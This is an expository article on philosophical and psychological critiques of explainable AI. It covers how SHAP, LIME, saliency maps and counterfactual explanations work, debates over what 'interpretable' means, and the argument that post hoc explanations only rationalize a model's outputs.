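# Philosophical and Psychological Critiques of Explainable AI

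## What explainable AI is and what it promises

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. These systems are mostly machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions that a computer has fitted to past examples. A model turns new inputs, such as the entries on a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score. In the 1970s, researchers were already building programs that could explain their conclusions, but the field took its present name and shape after 2016, when DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on the subject.

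Advocates of XAI usually argue that people who get an explanation of what a system did will understand the system. They expect this understanding to lead people to trust the system, or at least to trust it when they should, and this trust to lead to better decisions. Philosophers have questioned whether the methods' outputs count as explanations. Psychologists have tested whether receiving them improves people's understanding, trust or decisions. Much of the dispute depends on what the methods compute.

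### Why a trained model can be opaque to its makers

In an ordinary program, somebody wrote each rule and can usually say what it is for. The developers of a machine-learning model instead specify a general form for the function (in a neural network, layers of simple units joined by numerical weights), a measure of error, and a procedure for reducing that error on a set of examples. The procedure adjusts the weights in many small steps, and nobody chooses the weights individually. A developer can print out every weight and still not know why a loan applicant got a particular score, because individual weights may not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

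Larger networks are harder to explain. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs: race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. Even that network had 941 weights. The leading networks of the time had more than ten million adjustable numbers, while human working memory holds around seven items. Wachter and colleagues thought it unclear whether a humanly comprehensible account of the logic behind a single decision by such a network could exist, let alone be conveyed to a layperson.

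People use the term "black box" for two different obstacles, secrecy and complexity. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies it both to models whose internals an observer cannot access and to models whose internals are known but too complex to follow. A bank could end the secrecy by publishing its scoring formula, but that would do little about complexity, which is the problem most XAI methods address.

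Older AI systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, drew conclusions from rules that people had written by hand, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. DARPA observed in its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), that such systems were expensive to build and broke down in messy real conditions. The machine learning systems that replaced them worked better but did not provide a readable trace of their inference steps.

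### Simple models and explanations after the fact

There are two ways to respond. One is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. A lender might give applicants two points for a past default and one for a low income, and refuse anyone with three. An applicant can redo the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

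The other response is a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. Many of these methods only need to feed inputs to the model and read the outputs, so they work on almost any model. But because the explanation is separate from the model, its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computes) is an open question. So is the relation between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

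People usually accept opaque models for the sake of accuracy. DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between predictive performance and explainability, with deep neural networks the most accurate but least explainable, and decision trees the reverse. Gunning and Aha graphed this trade-off in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, but they called the graph "notional", meaning that it was not based on measurements. Some of the programme's own results don't fit the trade-off well. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that a technique built from explanation algorithms, which checks whether an image classifier is using the right evidence, raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

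### How four common methods work

A feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for its share in the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the case. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of each movement can depend on the order of revealing, so the calculation runs through every order and averages the results. In symbols, the share of input i is

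φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, this is the only one to meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output. An input that is missing must get zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets doubles with every added input, and software therefore estimates the values, often on the assumption that the inputs are independent of one another.

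LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a local surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate thousands of variants of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the original model on each variant and fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original case. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the model f among variants weighted by their closeness π, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will be faithful to a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the case.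 They also note that if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of image patches can express that.

A saliency map is a picture that marks the pixels to which an image classifier's score is most sensitive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any given image. The weights in this approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. For colour images, the method keeps the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although they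 had not trained their network on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4% in a competition whose winner had 29.9%. The maps do not show what it was about the marked pixels that affected the score.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such explanations, Wachter and colleagues, who give this example, hold the model f fixed and search for an altered input x′ that makes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) small. The first term penalizes distance from the desired output y′, and the search increases its weight λ until the output is close enough. The second term penalizes distance from the person's actual data x. Their preferred distance measure adds up the changes in each variable, scaled by how much that variable normally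 varies, which tends to produce explanations that change only one or two variables.

The results depend heavily on the choice of distance. On the law-school data, an early version of the search proposed meaningless fractional and negative values for race. After repairs, the results were readable. One student would have had an average predicted score with an exam result of 34.0. Another would have had an average predicted score with an exam result of 33.5 and if the student "were 'white'", which shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

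### A loan example

Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score of 1 to applicants with both a low income and a past default, and 0 to everyone else. Each trait occurs in half of applicants, independently of the other, so a quarter have both and the average score is 0.25. How much of the score does SHAP assign to each trait for an applicant who has both?

With nothing known, the expected score is 0.25. Once the low income is known, the applicant has an even chance of having defaulted as well, and the expected score rises to 0.5. The past default on its own also raises it to 0.5. With both known, the score is 1. There are two orders in which to reveal the traits:

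| Order of revealing | Low income adds | Past default adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then default | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Default, then income | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The shares correctly sum to 1 (0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375), but a reader could easily misuse them. Someone who took 0.375 to be the amount the default added would expect the same applicant without the default to score 0.625, but the model would give that applicant 0. The Shapley values are correct, but they do not show that the model's rule requires both traits at once.

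The other methods give different answers about the same applicant. LIME would switch traits off and fit a weighted sum to the results. If all four combinations count equally, the best fit is −0.25 + 0.5 × (low income) + 0.5 × (past default), so each trait gets 0.5, and the surrogate predicts 0.75 where the model says 1. Counting only the closest variants pushes both coefficients towards 1. The figure therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses, and Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for settling such choices by rule of thumb. A counterfactual search finds two answers at the same distance: the score would have been 0 without the default, and it would have been 0 without the low income. Only one of these is any use to an applicant who might find a better-paid job but cannot undo a default, which is one reason why Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.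 (A saliency map has nothing to work with here, because this score jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful derivative.)

These answers are all correct, but they respond to different questions about one very simple rule, and a person who receives just one of them may not know which question it answers.

### The promises

DARPA's call of August 2016 is the most influential statement of what XAI is for. The agency wanted techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output but didn't build it, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, or a test operator deciding when to use an autonomous vehicle. In its briefing slides, DARPA condensed the idea into questions such a user might ask the machine, including "When can I trust you?" In a hint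 of the trouble to come, DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning (the quotation marks are DARPA's).

Gunning and Aha later described the steps by which an explanation could benefit a user. The explanation contributes to the user's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves. The mental model, together with the system's recommendations, may improve or harm performance on the task, and all of this affects the user's trust, which may be appropriate or inappropriate. The scheme allows for failure at every step, and the programme planned to measure the steps separately by comparing users who got explanations with users who got partial ones or none.

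Studies with some 12,700 participants produced mixed results. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and that the effort of interpreting them could hinder users. He also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. That would be the most valuable finding if it held generally, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people worse at detecting a system's errors.

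Researchers who built the methods made similar promises. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". Ribeiro and colleagues worried that people will not use a model they do not trust, and argued that a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu can judge whether to accept the prediction, provided the explanation is "faithful and intelligible". In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism class. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion and that the classifier would fail elsewhere. This is evidence that an explanation can help somebody withhold trust, but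 the flaw was obvious once the explanation revealed it, whereas a loan officer who sees 0.375 for low income has no such clear sign that something is wrong.

Press coverage tended to omit DARPA's qualifier that users should trust AI "appropriately". Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) opened with the claim that people probably won't trust AI systems whose decisions they can't understand. McGill University's *A new research trend?* (2016), a news item from the same month, used bank loans and job applications as examples and warned that how AI works can be a mystery "even to the AI's programmers". When a user rightly stops trusting a bad system, a programme that aims at appropriate trust has succeeded, but it would look like a failure by the simpler standard in the press coverage.

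In Europe, the promise took the form of law and official guidance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, though Wachter and colleagues deny that this amounts to a binding right to an explanation. They still urged organisations to offer counterfactuals voluntarily, partly because they considered trust essential to society's acceptance of algorithmic decisions. Mittelstadt reports that in 2020 the UK's data-protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute distinguished six kinds of explanation, covering the rationale for a decision, responsibility for it, the data behind it, its fairness, its safety and its social impact. He adds that transparency is among the most common principles in the ethics frameworks published by governments, civil-society groups and AI companies.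 Among the possible uses of interpretability and transparency, he lists auditing, legal compliance, debugging, detecting bias and building user trust.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, have lists of this length in mind when they call XAI algorithms "a supposed panacea for virtually every concern" about machine learning. They quote a series of publications that tie explanation to trust, one of which states that "in order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". They find the same reasoning throughout. An author notes that a model lacks some capability, such as interpretability, offers an algorithm that supplies it, and assumes that a goal such as trust will follow. Renftle and colleagues object that this last step lacks support. People may hear an explanation and remain unconvinced, and they may come to trust a system without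 one because it has performed well before or because they trust whoever recommends it. The paper also argues that current methods can answer a spam filter user's questions only if those questions come down to how one might represent the filter as a simple function of attributes that people understand.

### Where the critics attack

Put together, these statements amount to an argument in four steps:

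1. XAI methods give people an accurate account of why a system produced its output.
2. People who receive such an account come to understand the system.
3. People who understand the system trust it (in DARPA's version, as far as it deserves).
4. People who trust it in this way make better decisions with it.

Few advocates explicitly defend all four, and DARPA's own scheme treats trust and performance as outcomes to measure side by side. Still, most of the public case for XAI depends on something like the whole sequence.

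According to the rationalization objection, the first step fails because post hoc explanations justify an output without showing what produced it. Evidence about self-explanations, in which a language model states how or why it produced an answer, is also relevant to this step. Moral philosophers raise the separate objection that a lender could accurately describe what caused a refusal without giving the applicant a good reason for it. Psychological research on the sense of understanding casts doubt on the second step, because people can feel that they have understood something when they have not.

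Critics of the third step cite experiments in which explanations with no information in them produced as much trust as real ones. They also argue that the goal should be trustworthiness, meaning that a system deserves trust, rather than trust itself. Studies of overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, cast doubt on the fourth step. Disputes over what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean affect the whole argument, since nobody can test whether explainability produces trust without first deciding what counts as explainability. Some defenders of opaque models reject the demand for explanation, arguing that human decision-makers cannot explain themselves to this standard either.

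Most of these criticisms concern the promise to users and to the people whom decisions affect. Developers who use the same tools to find faults in their own models claim less for them. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to change direction, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

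## Disputes over what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean

Researchers do not agree on what makes a model explainable. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science research on explanation, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes the two and calls the word "explanation" misleading. Rudin's distinction allows the common criticism that a model is explainable but not interpretable, which would be a contradiction in Miller's terms.

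### Several ideas under one name

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that papers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant. Lipton reviewed the literature to see whether the papers shared an unwritten definition and concluded that there was no single definition, which meant that the claims only looked scientific.

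Lipton starts by asking why people want interpretability. The usual way to score a model is to compare its predictions with the right answers, which works just as well for a black box. People who also ask for interpretability must therefore want something the score does not measure. For instance, a hiring model should find productive employees lawfully and ethically, but developers usually cannot optimise directly for legality and ethics.

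Lipton finds five such goals. One is trust, which is ambiguous. If trusting a model means expecting it to be accurate, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But a police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately without trusting it to allow for racial bias in the records. Another goal is causality. Researchers hope to use a model to find possible causes, although training guarantees only associations. People also want transferability, meaning the model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. The other two goals are informativeness, which means giving a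 human decision-maker more information than the answer alone, and fair and ethical decisions.

Researchers propose equally varied properties to meet these goals. Some are post hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, verbal accounts or lists of similar cases. Others are forms of what Lipton calls transparency. A model is "simulatable" if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is "decomposable" if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has "algorithmic transparency" if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, say, that training will settle on a unique solution. Humans have none of these forms of transparency, so people who call humans interpretable because humans can explain their actions must mean post hoc explanation.

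A model can have one of these properties and lack another, which is why Lipton doubts that linear models (weighted sums of their inputs) are always easier to interpret than deep networks. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. The weights can also be misleading, since the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. And to match a deep network's accuracy, developers often have to give a linear model heavily processed inputs that mean little to anyone, while the network can take raw ones. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a forum post, extends the doubt to models with labelled parts, arguing that a modeller can label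 a node "tree", but checking that it tracks trees is as hard as checking what a neuron tracks.

These conceptual points don't show that simple models fail in practice. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, cite user studies in which short rule lists and sparse linear models did well. Lipton's doubt applies mainly to models that are large or have obscure inputs. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, later answered the question "Is a linear model interpretable?" separately for each sense of the word. By Lipton's account, a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, and it might provide verbal explanations with the help of a post hoc method, but it does not explain how the world it makes predictions about works. Lipton thinks the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker.

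### Krishnan's two arguments

Lipton wanted researchers to replace the term with more specific ones. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that they need an equivalent at all. One of Krishnan's arguments is about meaning:

1. To call an algorithm interpretable is to say that people can understand it.
2. "Understand" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms.
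3. Without an adequate account of a concept, nobody can tell whether a technical feature captures it.
4. So nobody can show that a technical feature, such as having few weights, makes an algorithm interpretable.

The word "understand" is vague. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three things a person might be supposed to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. A person can understand one of these without another. Tracing a signal's path through a network, for example, shows the inner workings but not the justification, just as a report on one's neurons doesn't answer "why do you think so?"

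The third premise is too strong. People can tell without a definition that a lender's three-point rule is easier to understand than a network with ten million weights. They need a definition for disputed cases, such as a linear model with 500 inputs. A researcher could stipulate one, for example by calling a model interpretable if most people can work out its output by hand within five minutes. That would be a good measurement, but it would not show that doctors or regulators meant this when they asked for interpretable models.

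Krishnan's other argument is about ends:

1. In many cases, people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination.
2. They can achieve these ends in ways that do not involve interpreting the algorithm.
3. People who treat interpretability as the problem will overlook those other ways.
4. So, where possible, they should discuss the ends directly.

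Krishnan's complaint about the usual approach is that it ends up "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

### Would an audit be enough?

Suppose a company's hiring model shortlists 30% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants. Anyone with the model's decisions and the applicants' sex can find this gap, and check whether it closes after the company retrains the model, without knowing how the model works. So far, the example supports Krishnan. An explanation of one woman's rejection would be much less useful, because a single case doesn't show a gap between groups.

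But an audit only finds the gaps that somebody looks for. Suppose that a second model receives equal numbers of applications from four groups and shortlists them at these rates:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

This model passes separate audits by sex and by age, yet older women have a third of the chance that older men have. Auditing each combination of sex and age would reveal this gap, but the number of combinations multiplies with every added trait, and the groups soon become too small to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), argue that people need interpretability precisely when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and their examples include biases that nobody thought of in advance. The classifier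 that recognised atheists by the word "Posting" had such a bias, since no auditor would have thought to check for that word.

An audit also does not settle whether a gap is unjust. A hiring model might shortlist a higher share of men because the job requires a licence that more men hold, or because the model marks people down for career breaks, and the shortlisting rates could be identical in both cases. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Joshua Kroll (2018) discusses the COMPAS risk scores that inform bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that the system wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll points out that this gap follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everybody. The audit still revealed a fairness problem that people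 had not noticed, but the gap alone was not evidence of a hidden racial rule. Outcomes also have a limited role in discrimination law, according to the law-review article *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), which contrasts outcome with justification.

Krishnan could reply that the company has other ways of finding the cause, such as examining the training data or submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. This is reasonable, but the paired test produces a counterfactual explanation, namely that the model would have shortlisted this person without the break. Whether the company has then managed without interpretability depends on what the word covers. The argument about ends therefore depends on a term that Krishnan, in the argument about meaning, criticizes as vague.

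An audit is therefore not enough on its own, although it handles part of the task better than explanations of single decisions do. This does not undermine Krishnan's conclusion, which is modest. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan says that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concepts. In a similar and more recent proposal, *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that "justifiability" serves goals such as procedural fairness and contestability better than transparency does. But they define it as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct, and Krishnan found the word "understanding" unclear.

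### Is anything too complex to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues agree that the vocabulary is confused, but they think philosophers of science settled the meaning of "explanation" well enough decades ago. They use four accounts of it. A deductive-nomological explanation deduces an event from particular facts and at least one law. An inductive-statistical explanation shows that a statistical law makes the event probable. A causal-mechanical explanation places the event among physical processes and their interactions, and a new-mechanist explanation describes the parts and activities that regularly produce it.

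Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in clinical use. To explain one classification deductively, they would list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable category, which together entail the classification. No radiologist could take all this in, but they say it is still an explanation. More generally, they argue that if a result follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when someone replaces the law with a hundred detailed laws that jointly imply it. They conclude that adding complexity never makes a thing less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis.

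In their view, complexity damages understanding, which requires an explanation plus something that varies from person to person. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is therefore really one between accuracy and understandability. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that somebody finds easier to understand. For example, one can interpret a network that computes the absolute value of a number "locally" by covering only positive inputs, where the output equals the input. LIME's interpretations are both local and approximate. Developers can also imitate a whole network with a decision tree, but an accurate imitation tends to need a very large tree, which removes much of the gain in understanding.

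In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez replies that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has one. If the word instead means a true account that somebody could write down, the thesis is false, because the outputs of deep networks often have no such account. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading as irrelevant to machine learning, so the dispute is about the second reading.

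Páez finds a problem with each of the four models of explanation. Deductive explanations need general laws, but a list of one network's weights is only a collection of particular facts about a device built for one purpose. Statistical explanations address why the network is usually right, not why it gave a particular output. Causal and mechanist explanations rely on an analogy, because the "signals" that pass between artificial neurons are numbers in a calculation. The computer's circuits are physical, but Páez sees no way to match events in them to steps in the calculation.

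The point about laws is good, though Páez weakens it by saying elsewhere in the chapter that a model resembles a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Another of Páez's objections is less convincing. Páez infers that nobody can verify which weights produced a given output, because many different settings of the weights can produce equally accurate networks. But a developer who has the trained network can read its weights. An outsider may be unable to, but that is because the weights are secret rather than because the network is complex.

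Both sides accept that a printout of the weights would not help a radiologist. Their more important disagreement is about truth. Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding requires an explanation and that explanations must be accurate. Páez points out that this would disqualify the simplified stand-in models that much of XAI produces. Páez thinks a stand-in can give real understanding if it is "true enough" for the purpose, and proposes replacing the word "explainable" with "understandable". Fleisher's *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* also uses understanding to define the disputed terms. A new label would not by itself answer Krishnan, but Páez also proposes testing how well people understand a system by how well they can use what they know, for example to work out what would have happened with different inputs or to repair the system.

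### Whether software is ever inscrutable

Kroll thinks the discussion focuses too much on mechanisms. People build or buy software for a purpose, and whoever deploys it has judged it fit for that purpose. Outsiders can ask for the grounds of that judgement: what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the result. They can also study the system's inputs and outputs. Kroll therefore argues that calling a system inscrutable is a "category error", because it blames the technology for something its owners chose. Kroll would call it malpractice if a company could not say why its system is adequate.

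This is a useful corrective for regulators, who can demand design records and test results without waiting for better XAI methods. But it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, and that audits can never guarantee to uncover them. Design records describe the data and objective the developers chose, but the developers did not choose what the model learned from that data. A bank's files might show exactly why it adopted a scoring model without explaining why the model rejected a particular applicant.

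### Assumptions inside the methods

Researchers who agree to explain an image classifier by marking important pixels may still disagree about what would make the marks correct. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examine the original papers behind well-known methods to determine whether each method assumes that there is a fact about what explains the output, and how it assumes people can discover that fact. They compare four saliency methods that use variations of the same calculation.

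| Method | What it does | What it assumes | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel | The explanation exists, and the calculation gives it | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | Also weights the network's internal feature maps by importance | The explanation exists, and a good one locates the object | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the score among the pixels | An explanation is what its designers define it to be, and visual evidence supports it | Interpretive |
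| Integrated gradients | Adds up sensitivities between a reference image and the actual one | An input has an explanation only relative to a reference | Postmodern |

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that small technical changes can alter what counts as an explanation under a given method, and that critics who judge all methods by one standard may misjudge some of them. They also advise medical researchers, who assume a reality independent of the observer, to choose methods based on the same assumption.

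Mattioli and colleagues' table is more persuasive than their labels. They class DeepLIFT, a reference-based method, as postmodern, but class its combination with SHAP as realist because the reference then comes from the training data. A doctor could use either if told what the reference was. "Why did this scan score higher than an average one?" is an ordinary question with a factual answer. Mattioli and colleagues also acknowledge that later researchers may justify a method on different grounds from its inventors, so the classification describes the original papers better than the tools.

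### What a definition has to state

Despite their differences, Lipton, Kroll, Erasmus and colleagues, and Buchholz all consider who an explanation is for. Lipton complains that researchers invoke doctors who "won't accept" a black box but rarely ask doctors what they want. Kroll says that transparency depends on "who must learn what". Erasmus and colleagues make understandability relative to the user. Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) requires specifying the topic (what needs explaining), the stakeholder (to whom), the goal (why) and the instrument (how). The first three define the task, and the choice of instrument should follow from them.

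On this approach, the claim that a hiring model is explainable can be tested only once it specifies who will use the explanation and what they should be able to do with it. For example, one could test whether rejected applicants can use the explanation to name a change that would have put them on the shortlist, or whether an engineer can use it to find out if the model penalises career breaks. The same explanation might pass the first test and fail the second.

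## Whether an after-the-fact account explains the model or only rationalizes its output

Rationalizing a decision means giving a respectable reason for it that played no part in making it. According to the rationalization objection, post hoc explanations do this for a model's outputs. The philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends XAI, quotes Babic and colleagues (2021) calling such explanations "fool's gold" and their result "ersatz understanding".

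The best-known version of the argument comes from Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*:

1. A post hoc explanation comes from a second model that imitates the black box.
2. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, it could replace it, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So wherever people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.
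4. People who receive an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.
5. So they cannot trust the explanation, and it gives them no grounds to trust the black box.

If a second model used to explain a black box agrees with it 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Rudin adds that even near-perfect agreement would not guarantee a correct explanation, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well using race. A defendant might then read that the model predicted an arrest because they are black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped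 to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

The step from "not a perfect match" to "wrong" is sound for surrogates such as LIME's, which make their own predictions. But an explanation can also be true and incomplete. "Without the default, this applicant's score would have been 0" is exactly true of the lender's model in the earlier example, but it cannot replace the model because it covers only one applicant. Rudin separately objects to incomplete explanations. In one example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical, so neither explains why the classifier would choose one label over the other. Researchers who show only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Rudin prefers to call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

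People can sometimes tell where an explanation is wrong, because anyone who can run both the model and its surrogate can compare their outputs on a given case. In the loan example, LIME's surrogate gave 0.75 where the model gave 1. But this comparison would not expose the problem in the race example, and a loan applicant usually cannot run either model. Afroogh and colleagues note that surrogates tend to be less accurate for borderline cases, which are the ones people most want explained. They also cite research in which faithfulness varied with people's race and gender.

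### Three lending rules with one explanation

In the earlier example, a lender's model scored applicants 1 if they had both a low income and a past default, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a second lender uses an additive rule, which starts at 0.25, adds 0.375 for each trait an applicant has and subtracts 0.375 for each one they lack. A third lender gives 1 to anyone with at least one of the traits and −2 to people with neither. The scores are points, not probabilities, so they can be negative. As before, each trait occurs in half of applicants, independently of the other.

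| | Both-traits rule | Additive rule | Either-trait rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both traits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with low income only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score with past default only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score with neither | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP share of each trait, for an applicant with both | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fall in that applicant's score without the default | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

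The applicant gets the same explanation from all three lenders. If the lenders refuse anyone who scores above 0.2, an applicant who has the default removed from their record will get a loan under the both-traits rule but be refused again under the other two. The applicant cannot tell from the attribution which will happen.

There are infinitely many such rules. Any rule that gives t to people with exactly one trait and −2t to people with neither produces the same average and the same shares, but removing the default lowers the applicant's score by 1 − t. If t is greater than 1, removing the default raises the score. This is possible because SHAP compares the applicant's score with an average that includes people with neither trait. Changes to their scores can cancel out changes to the scores of people with exactly one trait, which determine the effect of removing the default.

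Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate terms for its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods that Mattioli and colleagues compared. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the case, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. They judge the user's rule for deciding by how often it is right under each hypothesis in the worst case, across all the models the user might be facing. They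 show that for sufficiently flexible models, no such rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

The theorem requires that models be about as flexible as ordinary neural networks and that inputs take more than a few values, so the yes-or-no loan rules only illustrate it. It does not apply to linear models. It is also a worst-case result, and a real lender's model is not chosen to defeat the explanation. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods also failed on average, both in theory, for randomly drawn polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They mention a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid in general.

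They propose deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The loan applicant's question takes only one query, which runs the model again without the default. This is itself a post hoc method, and its answer is exactly right. The theorem is therefore a reason not to use attributions to answer "what if" questions, but it does not show that after-the-fact accounts are wrong in general.

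Another remedy is to add more numbers to the explanation. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg discussed a version of Shapley values with extra terms for combinations of inputs. Ordinary Shapley values represent a purely additive model faithfully, and the extended version does the same for any model if it includes combinations as large as the model's largest interaction. One extra term, for the pair of traits, would distinguish the three lending rules. But a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations of all sizes, so the full explanation of a complex model is no easier to read than the model itself.

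### Testing the methods

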